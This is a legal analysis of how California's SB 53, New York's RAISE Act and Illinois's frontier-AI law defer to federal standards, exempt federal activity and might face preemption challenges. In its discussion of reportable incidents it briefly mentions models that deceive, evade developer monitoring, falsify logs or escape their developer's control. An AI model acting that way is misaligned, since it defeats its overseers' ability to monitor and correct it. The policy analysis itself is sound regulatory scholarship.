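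Federal compliance in Illinois counts toward the whole act, so the term "safe harbor" is much more accurate there. The amount of protection depends on how the phrase "to the extent" is read. Morrison Foerster reads the provision as covering only the requirements of the act that correspond to the federal ones. On that reading, a federal law about incidents and audits would not excuse a company from publishing a transparency report. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* reads it more broadly, so that a developer that meets the federal requirements complies with the act. The narrower reading is more plausible, because a company can hardly meet a duty to publish by obeying a federal rule that doesn't mention publication. McDonald Hopkins also notes that the Illinois attorney general might enforce federal requirements that the federal government declined to enforce.

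Illinois's provision is broader, but its conditions are stricter. The federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act and require independent audits of large developers that are at least as demanding as the state's. A federal incident-reporting rule that doesn't require audits could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

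The Illinois text is drafted less carefully on how a designation ends. In the other two states, a developer loses its protection when the office revokes the designation. In Illinois, a developer is deemed compliant until it withdraws its declaration, and the agency's only stated duty is to publish updated guidance. A company could argue that it may keep relying on a federal standard after the agency has decided the standard is too weak.

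### Whether any federal standard qualifies

Only Cal OES has had the power to designate a federal standard so far, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Four federal measures are the most likely candidates, but none of them qualifies.

#### The June 2026 executive order

In June 2026 the White House ordered officials to create a voluntary system for certain developers to share models with the federal government before release, so that officials could assess national-security and cybersecurity risks. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), early access would last up to 30 days, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

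The system probably has the right purpose, since it addresses some of the dangers in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. Being voluntary doesn't rule it out either. But testing a model before release is different from reporting what went wrong with it. A developer could give the government a month's access, release the model, and lose control of it a year later without having any duty under the system to tell anyone.

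Another difficulty is that the federal list might omit models that the states count as frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the order sets no computing threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers.

The framework was also unfinished in mid-July. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote that the government was already testing models and hoped to have the framework in place by early August. The Information later reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Cal OES could not show that a standard was substantially equivalent to California's if the public, and perhaps Cal OES itself, could not read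 it. Federal officials could solve both problems by adding a section on incident reporting to the framework and publishing it.

#### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. OpenAI wanted California to accept agreements of this kind.

Agreements between an agency and a single company fail at the first step because they are not laws, regulations or guidance documents. Even if Cal OES read those terms broadly enough to include them, the agreements are mainly about evaluating models, so they would have the same gap as the executive order.

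The center could still provide the easiest route to a designation. If it published guidance on which AI incidents developers should report, how quickly and to whom, Cal OES could consider designating that guidance without any action by Congress. If the guidance were designated, developers that declared their intention to follow it would have a legal duty to do so under California law, but not under federal law. A federal technical agency would then influence reporting, and the state would impose the penalties.

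#### The federal cyber-incident rule

The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

This candidate is at least about incident reporting, and its deadline matches New York's. It may be stricter than the state laws for some events. If hackers stole a model's weights from a developer covered by the rule, the developer might have to report the theft even if nobody was hurt, which neither California nor New York requires.

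But the law is about attacks on computer systems. It was not written for a model that uses deception to evade its developer's monitoring, or one that helps someone release a pathogen without hacking. It also covers only companies in critical sectors, which may not include every frontier developer. An office could hardly find it substantially equivalent to a duty that covers all four kinds of critical safety incident. Its purpose also fits poorly, because Congress wrote it to help the government track and respond to cyberattacks of many sizes, most far smaller than a catastrophe.

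Neither state's clause lets an office designate a federal standard for one kind of incident and keep the state's rule for the others. If either did, the cyber rule might be useful for reporting stolen weights.

#### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

The closest match is the Great American AI Act, a proposal in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who favors federal control of interstate matters, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. A safety group quickly objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

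The draft borrows heavily from the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within California's deadlines, which are 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. However, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident differs in that it does not require anyone to have been hurt and omits deception by a model.

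Under that definition, the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have been reportable as a loss of control. The definition also partly makes up for the missing category, because a model that evades its developer's monitoring may often count as out of control. But a model could also falsify a log while staying inside a company's systems, and only the state laws clearly address that. Cal OES would have to decide whether a standard that is stronger on harmless escapes and weaker on deception is equivalent overall. Neither state's clause explains how to weigh these differences.

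The draft also covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the states require incident reports from every frontier developer. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it had any revenue and so fall outside the draft. This need not prevent a designation, because the option is voluntary and the start-up would remain under the state's rule.

The deadline is a bigger obstacle in New York, because a federal rule that allows 15 days is hard to call substantially equivalent to one that allows 72 hours. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline. The draft's requirement that large developers undergo audits every six months would probably satisfy Illinois, but the state might reject the draft over the deadline. The same federal law could therefore qualify in California but not in New York or Illinois.

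The draft would deal with overlapping laws differently, by barring states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law the most. If Congress set aside a state's reporting duty, developers would not need the option of meeting it through a federal standard.

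The option could still be useful under the draft for two reasons. First, the draft would preserve state laws on what happens after deployment, such as the distribution and use of AI products, and a state might argue that these include its duty to report incidents involving released models. Second, preemption would expire after three years. If the federal reporting rules stayed in force, developers would then have to report to both CAISI and the states, which would make the option more useful than at any earlier time.

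The draft has not become law. A separate House bill drawn from it proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the bill's introduction on 23 July. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### How far the option makes the rules uniform

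If a suitable federal standard existed and all three states designated it, a developer could write one incident report instead of four. That would help a company in the first hours after an accident, when the people who understand what happened are also trying to stop it. Designating a federal standard would not remove differences in the states' other duties, such as Illinois's audits or New York's disclosure statement and fee.

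Critics can fairly object that each state decides for itself whether the federal standard is good enough. Cal OES, a financial regulator in New York and an emergency agency in Illinois could reach three different conclusions about the same federal document, and the different deadlines make this quite likely. More states may follow, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Each new law could add another official who can reject the federal standard.

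This reverses the arrangement for workplace safety. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state may run its own safety program if the federal Labor Department finds it at least as effective as the federal one. With frontier AI, state officials would judge whether a federal program is strong enough to replace theirs. People who believe the national government should be responsible for catastrophic risk will object that federal officials should be the ones making that judgment.

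Supporters of the state laws reply that without this check, a weak federal standard could displace a stronger state one. An agency under pressure from industry might publish guidance that asked companies to report incidents once a year, or only when they thought it appropriate. Companies could then follow that guidance instead of state law, and the states would learn almost nothing about incidents. Newsom's insistence on standards that "maintain or exceed" SB 53's protections shows that California wanted to prevent this.

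The reply is convincing for guidance and voluntary programs, which an agency can issue or withdraw without a vote in Congress. It is weaker for a federal statute. Congress might study the problem and choose a 15-day deadline because companies need that time to investigate properly, yet New York could still require reports within 72 hours. Congress could, however, end the disagreement at any time by preempting the state rule.

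A state seeking a compromise with critics could accept any mandatory reporting system that Congress enacted for frontier models, while still applying the equivalence test to federal guidance. The state might lose some information if Congress set a low standard, but it could more credibly claim to be filling a gap until the federal government acted.

The states' requirements may also change. California could, for example, adopt OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models still in training or evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had found such safeguards costly and slow to build. If the Legislature required developers to report more kinds of incidents, a previously equivalent federal standard might no longer be equivalent, and Cal OES would have to revoke its designation.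 Companies relying on the standard would then go back to filing state reports.

Some advocates of strict rules see this flexibility as a reason to keep the states involved. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that updating a federal law can take years even when there is broad agreement on the change, while California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. The group warned that Congress could lock in a standard that the technology would soon outgrow, unless it gave an agency the power to change which developers, models and incidents the law covered. The Obernolte-Trahan draft partly addresses this concern by giving the Commerce Department rulemaking power.

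So far, the states have achieved more uniformity by copying one another than by deferring to federal standards. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for states passing matching laws until they amount to a national standard. Lehane supports this as a temporary measure but argues that states should not be asked to manage significant national-security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. The federal-compliance option fits that position fairly well, because it would let federal experts take over incident reports while the states kept their publication rules.

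The option to comply through a federal standard can spare developers some duplicate paperwork, but it would not satisfy Frazier or the White House, who object to states setting any rules for frontier development. A company that used the option would still answer to California for its framework and to New York for its incident reports, and the states would still decide when a federal standard was good enough.

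## Exemptions for federal activity, federal contracts and preempted applications

Federal agencies buy and run frontier models, sometimes for military purposes, so a state law about those models could interfere with defense work. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude risks that arise from lawful federal activity. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law preempts it, and it directs a state department to recommend definitions that match federal ones. The RAISE Act has no equivalent of these three provisions.

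### Lawful activity of the federal government

Both laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If the Air Force lawfully used a frontier model to disable an enemy's power grid and caused $2 billion in damage, the developer would not have had to cover that risk in its framework or summarize it in a transparency report.

The exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so it removes one kind of risk from the developer's duties but doesn't exempt any model, company or contract. Duties that don't depend on that definition still apply. Two of the four types of critical safety incident, injuries from tampering with model weights and injuries from loss of control of a model, are defined without reference to catastrophic risk. If the Navy lost control of a model running a shipyard crane and the crane crushed a mechanic's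 hand, the developer would have to report it, even if the Navy had acted lawfully.

The word "lawful" could cause problems, because a state attorney general arguing that the exclusion didn't apply would have to persuade a court that a federal operation was illegal. Courts dislike giving states that kind of power over federal operations. In *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that California's ban on private detention facilities would give the state a "virtual power of review" over the detention decisions of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which relied almost entirely on private facilities in California.

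The exclusion probably does not cover a contractor's own conduct. The definition starts with risks from "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model and then excludes activity of the federal government, which suggests that a developer's activity is distinct from the government's. A company that trains a model for the Army is still doing its own development, so the risk that hackers could steal the weights from its servers still counts.

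A harder case is a company engineer who runs the model on an Army network under an officer's orders. Courts sometimes treat a contractor's work as the government's own. In the Ninth Circuit's *The Boeing Company v. Raphael* (2014), Boeing was cleaning up the Santa Susana site under a federal contract, and a California law required it to make the land fit for subsistence farming. The court held that the state was directly regulating the Energy Department's cleanup. A developer could argue by analogy that its engineer's work is federal activity, but that argument would be harder to make for training and storing a model that it also sells to the public.

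SB 53 repeats the exclusion in its whistleblower rules. An employee worried about the consequences of an agency's lawful use of a model therefore cannot rely on the act's protection for warnings about catastrophic danger, but can still report a violation of the act.

### California's contract clause

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal entity. The act doesn't define a strict conflict. The natural reading is that the developer cannot comply with both the contract and the act, so a duty that only made the contract more expensive would not qualify.

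The outcome is less clear when the developer could ask for permission to disclose. Defense contracts often forbid a contractor to release even unclassified information about the work unless the contracting officer approves. In *PLIVA v. Mensing*, a case about generic drug labels, the Supreme Court found a conflict between state and federal law even though the manufacturers could have asked the federal regulator for help. That ruling favors developers, but a California court interpreting a state exemption could still expect them to ask first.

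The clause covers a contract with any federal body on any subject, so a secrecy term in a contract with the Postal Service would count. It applies even if the developer asked for the term, and the developer does not have to tell Cal OES that it is relying on the clause. But the contract must be between the agency and the developer, and agencies often get software through another company. In 2024, for example, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would supply Anthropic's models to defense and intelligence agencies. If the agency's contract is only with the intermediary, the clause does not literally apply.

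The wording comes from *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill added that a developer's duties continued for any use outside the federal contract, even if a federal agency had already used the model. SB 53 has no such sentence. If an agency's contract forbids disclosing any evaluation results for a model that the company also sells to the public, the company could argue that it may leave those results out of its ordinary transparency report. The Attorney General would reply that the legislature did not mean to let one federal customer keep information from the public, but the text favors the company.

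### How New York lost its clauses

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE bill that Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced in March 2025, contained a contract clause, the sentence from SB 1047 about other uses, and a preemption clause. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an archived copy of the version that legislators passed that June, contains none of them. The June version also lacks the March bill's yearly audit and whistleblower protections, so accounts that attribute those two provisions to the act Hochul signed in December 2025 are describing the earlier bill.

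When legislators rewrote the act in 2026, they added the federal-activity exclusion in the same words as SB 53 but did not restore the other clauses. The New York State Senate text has only a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down part of it. SB 53 also has a severability clause.

New York loses nothing by omitting a preemption clause, because valid federal law prevails with or without one. California's clause only restates existing law.

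### Matching federal definitions

The first recommendations from California's Department of Technology are due by 1 January 2027. The department must align them with federal definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the terms that bear most directly on national security. It must also consider similar thresholds in federal guidance, but it can reject them.

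If Congress enacted the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, the department would have to recommend a similar revenue minimum for frontier developers unless it thought this would defeat SB 53's purposes. It might well think so, because a start-up with little revenue can train a dangerous model. The Legislature could ignore the recommendation. The RAISE Act contains no such instruction, but New York's office may propose changes to the law in its annual reports.

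### An example: a model for a defense agency

Suppose that in March 2027 a large frontier developer delivers a model that a defense agency will use to find weaknesses in military networks. The company has substantially modified its public model for this purpose. The new version runs partly in New York, and only the agency and the company's own engineers can use it. The company signed its contract directly with the agency, and the contract forbids the company to disclose the results of any evaluation of the new version. The results are sensitive but not classified.

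Delivering the model to the agency counts as deployment because the agency is a third party and wants the model for real work rather than mainly for evaluation. The company must therefore publish a transparency report before or when it delivers the model.

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Still owed | Still owed |
| Basic facts in the transparency report, such as the release date and intended uses | Still owed, with redactions where national security requires them | The same |
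| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | Still owed, without the results | Still owed, with the results unless the company can justify a redaction |
| Internal-use summary | Still owed, without the results | Still owed, with no express exception for the results |
| Critical safety incident reports | Still owed | Still owed |
| No false or misleading statements | Still applies | Still applies |
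| Whistleblower protections | Still apply, with some doubt about evaluation results | None |
| Disclosure statement and fee | None | Still owed |

In California, the company would still have to publish that it had tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did under its framework. It could omit the results, and it probably would not have to say that it had done so. SB 53 requires a developer to note omissions and keep the unredacted information for five years only when it uses the redaction clause, and the company would be relying on the contract clause instead. It could not imply that the tests had gone well if they had not.

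In New York, the company would have to use the redaction clause. A contract is not itself a federal law, so the clause's ground for complying with federal law would apply only if a statute or regulation supported the secrecy term. But the company could easily justify the redaction on national-security grounds, since the results show how well a model can break into military networks. It would have to describe the redaction and keep the results for five years. The two states' laws would therefore have nearly the same effect on published documents. They would differ more if a civilian agency wanted secrecy only to avoid embarrassment, because New York's clause does not allow redactions for that reason.

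The internal-use summary is a bigger problem. If the company has assessed the catastrophic risk of its own engineers using the new version, New York requires a summary and gives the company no express right to redact it. The federal-activity exclusion doesn't help, because the risk comes from the company's use. The company could write the summary in very general terms, ask the agency for permission to tell the state, or argue in court that federal law overrides the duty.

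This contract would not prevent the developer from reporting an accident on a military network, because an accident is not an evaluation result. If the contract also banned any disclosure of how the model behaved, California's ordinary reporting duty would no longer apply, but New York's still would, at least as written. Both states would probably still require the 24-hour emergency warning, because the developer can give it to an appropriate federal authority.

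SB 53's ban on silencing safety staff extends to the contracts a developer signs. An employee could probably go to federal officials without breaching a federal agency's contract terms. It is doubtful that the employee could show the evaluation results to California's Attorney General, because the contract may forbid it.

### The protection that contractors already have

Even without these clauses, the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity would give federal agencies and their contractors some protection from state law. The doctrine dates to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the Bank of the United States. It is now narrower. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court explained that a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors, but a neutral law may raise the government's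 costs indirectly.

That case concerned Hanford, a former nuclear-weapons site in Washington State. The state had made it easier for federal contract workers there to claim compensation for illness, without doing the same for state or private workers. The federal government, which paid the claims, estimated that $17 million to $37 million was at stake. The justices unanimously struck the law down because it singled out the federal government.

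SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to every frontier developer regardless of its customers, so a claim that they discriminate against the federal government or its contractors would probably fail. The contractor in *GEO Group v. Ryan*, a 2026 case about an immigration detention center in Colorado, accepted similar reasoning. It did not dispute that the state's long-standing health and safety laws applied to it, and challenged only a new law aimed at facilities like its own.

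The closest precedent for the reporting duties is *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), a Supreme Court case about liquor. North Dakota required anyone shipping liquor into the state to file monthly reports, and it required labels on bottles that went directly to military bases. Five suppliers refused to ship to the bases, and a sixth raised its prices. All nine justices accepted the reporting rule, and five accepted the labels. A state can therefore require reports from a company that supplies the military, even when this makes supplies more expensive. The case is weaker support for AI reporting duties because the lead opinion relied partly on the special power over liquor that the Twenty-first Amendment gives states, and because a report on liquor shipments reveals much less about military capabilities than a report on an AI model.

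New York's disclosure statement is more vulnerable because a large developer must file it and pay the fee before it can run a frontier model in the state. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a federal contractor to get a state license before building on an air force base. New York's requirement is milder because the statute gives the office no power to reject a developer as unqualified. But if the state tried to stop a company with an unpaid fee from running a model for the Army, the company would have a good argument for immunity.

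Contractors also have a defense from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed off Virginia, and the copilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should not have opened outward against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

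- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

This defense concerns liability for injuries, so it would not excuse a missing report. It also fits commercial AI models poorly, since an agency that buys a finished model has rarely approved its design in detail. Developers may find the Court's reasoning more useful. State law had to yield because it required a different hatch from the one in the contract, and a developer could argue that a state duty to disclose what its contract keeps secret must yield for the same reason. A court might refuse to extend *Boyle* so far beyond defective equipment.

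### Whether the clauses keep states out of defense work

California's contract clause adds the most protection. Immunity doctrine lets neutral state laws burden contractors, and *Boyle* supports at best an uncertain argument about disclosure. Under the clause, a developer knows in advance that its contract prevails. The federal-activity exclusion adds a little protection because companies don't have to assess and report risks that agencies create. It adds almost nothing for the agencies, which states could not regulate directly anyway.

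These rules largely address the concern that California would interfere with defense work. The state cannot inspect a military model or block its delivery, and a federal agency can override a disclosure duty by writing a secrecy term into its contract. This gives federal agencies considerable power over a state transparency law. Critics of industry secrecy could reasonably call it a loophole, especially since it may be used without anyone outside the company and the agency knowing.

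New York's omission matters most when a contract affects how a company handles a model rather than what it discloses. Suppose a developer's framework promises three weeks of testing before any release, but an Army contract requires delivery of a new version within one week. In California, the contract would override the duty to follow the framework, while in New York the developer could face a civil penalty. The developer could argue that the act doesn't cover risks from the Army's lawful use, but the tests may also concern the risk of the model escaping the company's control.

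A developer can avoid this problem by writing an exception for urgent government work into its framework before it signs the contract. New York's Attorney General could also decline to sue a company for helping the Army. The missing clause will therefore rarely obstruct a defense project, but companies must rely on their own planning and the Attorney General's discretion. Restoring the contract clause from the March 2025 bill would protect them more firmly, and that bill's sentence about other uses would keep one agency's secrecy term from covering a model that the public also uses.

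## Whether the provisions help the laws survive a preemption challenge

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court, so the provisions that defer to the federal government are untested. The best guide to their chances is how courts have treated state laws on nuclear power, oil tankers, immigration and foreign sanctions.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

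In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws. It instructed the US Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force, which the Justice Department set up on 9 January 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws. It may argue that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are preempted by existing federal law, or are otherwise unlawful.

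The order gave the Commerce Department until 11 March to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws, and states with such laws could lose money from a federal broadband program. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would then consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. On 22 June, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Commerce had not published its evaluation, so the FCC was still waiting to begin.

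An FCC standard could threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act directly, because both are mainly reporting and disclosure laws. But an agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, and no statute gives the FCC authority over AI safety. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit let California enforce its own net-neutrality rules after the FCC's reclassification of broadband had left the agency without power to impose such rules itself. The court reasoned that an agency without authority to regulate a subject cannot keep states from regulating it.

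The order also told Commerce to look for laws that force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A free-speech challenge to SB 53 is a real possibility, and the federal-compliance option would do almost nothing to defeat it. The right to redact might help a little, because it reduces what a developer has to publish.

Some members of Congress wanted the RAISE Act on the Commerce Department's list. Rep. Gabe Evans of Colorado and Rep. Nick Langworthy of New York argued in a letter that generally applicable laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that the 19 February letter named Colorado's AI Act and the RAISE Act.

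The Justice Department has intervened in a lawsuit that xAI filed on 9 April against Colorado's AI law, which requires developers of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), it was the only state law that the December order mentioned specifically. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists the Commerce Clause among the grounds for xAI's six claims, but the Justice Department argued instead that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause. That argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because they don't regulate discrimination.

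Jung counts Colorado as the task force's first victory. But Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. A magistrate judge then paused enforcement until the court ruled on an injunction request that xAI had not yet filed. The judge did not rule that the law was invalid. By June Colorado's legislators had advanced a narrower replacement, so the case may never produce a ruling on the original law.

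Jung expects the Justice Department to find these cases harder without a private company as plaintiff. The natural plaintiffs against SB 53 are frontier developers, and although only one would need to sue, the largest have shown little interest in doing so. OpenAI welcomed the law, and Jung quotes Anthropic as arguing that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

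OpenAI could also raise preemption as a defense in the suit that the California Department of Justice announced in November. Because the complaint relies on general California statutes, a ruling in that case might have little bearing on SB 53.

### Field preemption

In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down Arizona's immigration-registration penalty even though it matched a federal rule. The Court held that when Congress occupies a whole field, "even complementary state regulation is impermissible".

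If Congress occupied the field of catastrophic AI risk in the same way, neither the federal-compliance option nor California's instruction to align its definitions with federal ones would help defend the laws. A state that is barred from regulating a subject also can't decide which federal standards are good enough.

*United States v. Locke* (2000) may be the precedent that most threatens the reporting duties. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Washington State wrote its own safety rules for tankers, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck down several of them. One was a duty to report certain accidents to the state, which the Court rejected because Congress had meant the Coast Guard's rules to be the only source of that duty. Courts usually presume that Congress did not intend to displace state health and safety laws. The justices refused to apply that presumption to tankers because the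 federal government had regulated shipping since the country's earliest years.

A challenger could argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require companies to report disasters in an area of strong federal interest. But *Arizona* and *Locke* both involved detailed federal legislation. Congress had passed an immigrant registration law in 1940 and later revised it, and tanker operators had to obey federal statutes, Coast Guard regulations and treaties. Frontier developers face no comparable body of federal law, so a challenger would have to rely only on the importance of national security.

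The Supreme Court has recently discouraged arguments of that kind. Virginia had banned uranium mining, and a company that wanted to develop the country's largest known deposit argued that federal control of nuclear safety overrode the ban. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Court upheld the ban 6–3 because the Atomic Energy Act regulates what happens to uranium after it leaves the ground but not mining on private land. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the lead opinion that "some brooding federal interest" is never enough for preemption, and that a challenger must identify a federal statute or a part of the Constitution that displaces the state law. Only two other justices joined that opinion, but the remaining three in the majority also based their decision on the Act.

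*Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) helps the states less than its outcome suggests. California had banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, even though federal law gave the federal government exclusive control of radiation safety. California had argued that plants with nowhere to put their waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay. The Court accepted this economic purpose but said that a ban based on safety fears would have been invalid.

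California's argument would not work for SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because their purpose is safety. If Congress passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for frontier models, much of both laws would probably fall within the exclusively federal field. Both laws are in a strong position against a preemption challenge today because Congress has not passed such a statute, and their deference provisions add little to that protection.

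Some state protections might survive even then. Vera English lost her job at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina after reporting radioactive contamination. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously let her sue under state law, although federal law gave nuclear whistleblowers a separate remedy. That precedent could help protect SB 53's whistleblower rules. Lawsuits over harm might also survive, since the Court held in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination.

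### Foreign affairs

The closest thing to judicial support for the exclusivity objection is *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), an inheritance case. Oregon refused to let people living abroad inherit property in the state unless their government gave Americans similar rights and let heirs keep what they inherited. In applying the rule, state judges passed judgment on communist governments. The Supreme Court held that Oregon had intruded on foreign affairs, without relying on a conflict with any federal statute or treaty.

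The Supreme Court has not struck down another state law on this ground alone, but the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, has continued to apply the doctrine. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), it struck down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide and their heirs more time to sue insurers. It concluded that the law's real purpose was to take a position on foreign policy, which is outside the state's traditional responsibilities.

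SB 53 and the RAISE Act are different because neither requires officials to judge a foreign government. A theft of model weights that injures someone is reportable whether the thief is a domestic hacker or a foreign intelligence service. The redaction clause is the exception. If a state attorney general challenged a national-security redaction, a judge might have to decide what China could do with the redacted text. That is a much smaller intrusion into foreign affairs than Oregon's, and the judge could ask for a federal agency's view. Still, the clause is meant to protect national security, and it could bring state courts closer to foreign affairs than the rest of the law does.

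A state law can be preempted even if it shares the federal government's goals. Massachusetts discouraged its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, whose military rulers were abusing human rights. Three months later Congress, which also wanted to put pressure on Burma, adopted more flexible sanctions that the President could adjust. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law because it weakened the President's bargaining position.

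*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) should worry California more, because it concerned a disclosure law. California required insurers to publish details of policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could find unpaid claims. President Clinton's agreements with Germany and other countries favored settling the claims through a voluntary international commission. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the state law interfered with this policy, although neither a federal statute nor the agreements expressly forbade it.

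A President can therefore sometimes displace a state disclosure law without Congress, but the Court relied on formal agreements with foreign governments and a long history of presidents using them to settle private claims. The Court showed the importance of that basis in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Court held that his instruction did not bind Texas.

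The December 2025 order resembles Bush's memorandum more than Clinton's agreements, because it expresses a President's wishes and no treaty or statute makes them binding on states. An agreement with another country to keep certain findings about AI models secret would be a stronger basis for preemption. The redaction clause would then let a developer obey both the state and federal governments by removing the findings from its published documents.

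### Conflict with federal law

The redaction clause also makes it much less likely that developers will face state and federal duties they cannot both obey. Most of the remaining risk comes from the confidential filings, particularly the copies of federal reports that New York would require.

Even there, a conflict would usually excuse one developer from one disclosure without invalidating the law. In *Rice v. Norman Williams* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California liquor law over a hypothetical conflict. SB 53's preemption clause supports the same approach, since it makes the law inapplicable only "to the extent" that federal law preempts it. A judge could reach the same result in New York without such a clause.

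A state law can also fail because it obstructs Congress's goals, even if companies could obey both state and federal law. This argument applies only if there is a federal law whose purpose the state law obstructs. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), Kansas had convicted three immigrants of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms. The men argued that the prosecutions interfered with federal control over the employment of unauthorized immigrants. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Constitution gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers".

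That reasoning weakens any claim that SB 53 is invalid because the White House wants lighter regulation of AI. It also means that the federal-compliance option adds almost no protection against preemption at present, because there is no federal reporting law for the state duty to obstruct.

The option would matter more if Congress created a reporting system but did not say whether states could keep their own. Suppose the federal deadline were 15 days and New York refused to designate the federal standard because its own deadline is 72 hours. A developer could meet both deadlines by reporting to New York first, so whether federal law preempted New York's deadline would depend on why Congress chose 15 days.

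The Supreme Court has decided similar cases both ways. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other safety devices, so states could not use lawsuits to effectively require airbags. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), federal approval of a drug's warning label set only a minimum, so states could require a stronger warning. *Geier* would favor the developer if Congress wanted companies to finish investigating before they reported, while *Wyeth* would favor New York if Congress only wanted every company to report within 15 days.

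New York could avoid this dispute by designating the federal standard, but that option protects the law only if officials choose to use it, so it is weaker evidence of deference than a rule that takes effect automatically. Cal OES has the same discretion, though California's 15-day deadline makes a disagreement less likely.

### When a failure to satisfy federal rules violates state law

The option could also create its own preemption problem. A developer that chooses the federal route violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard, so the state would be policing what a company tells a federal agency.

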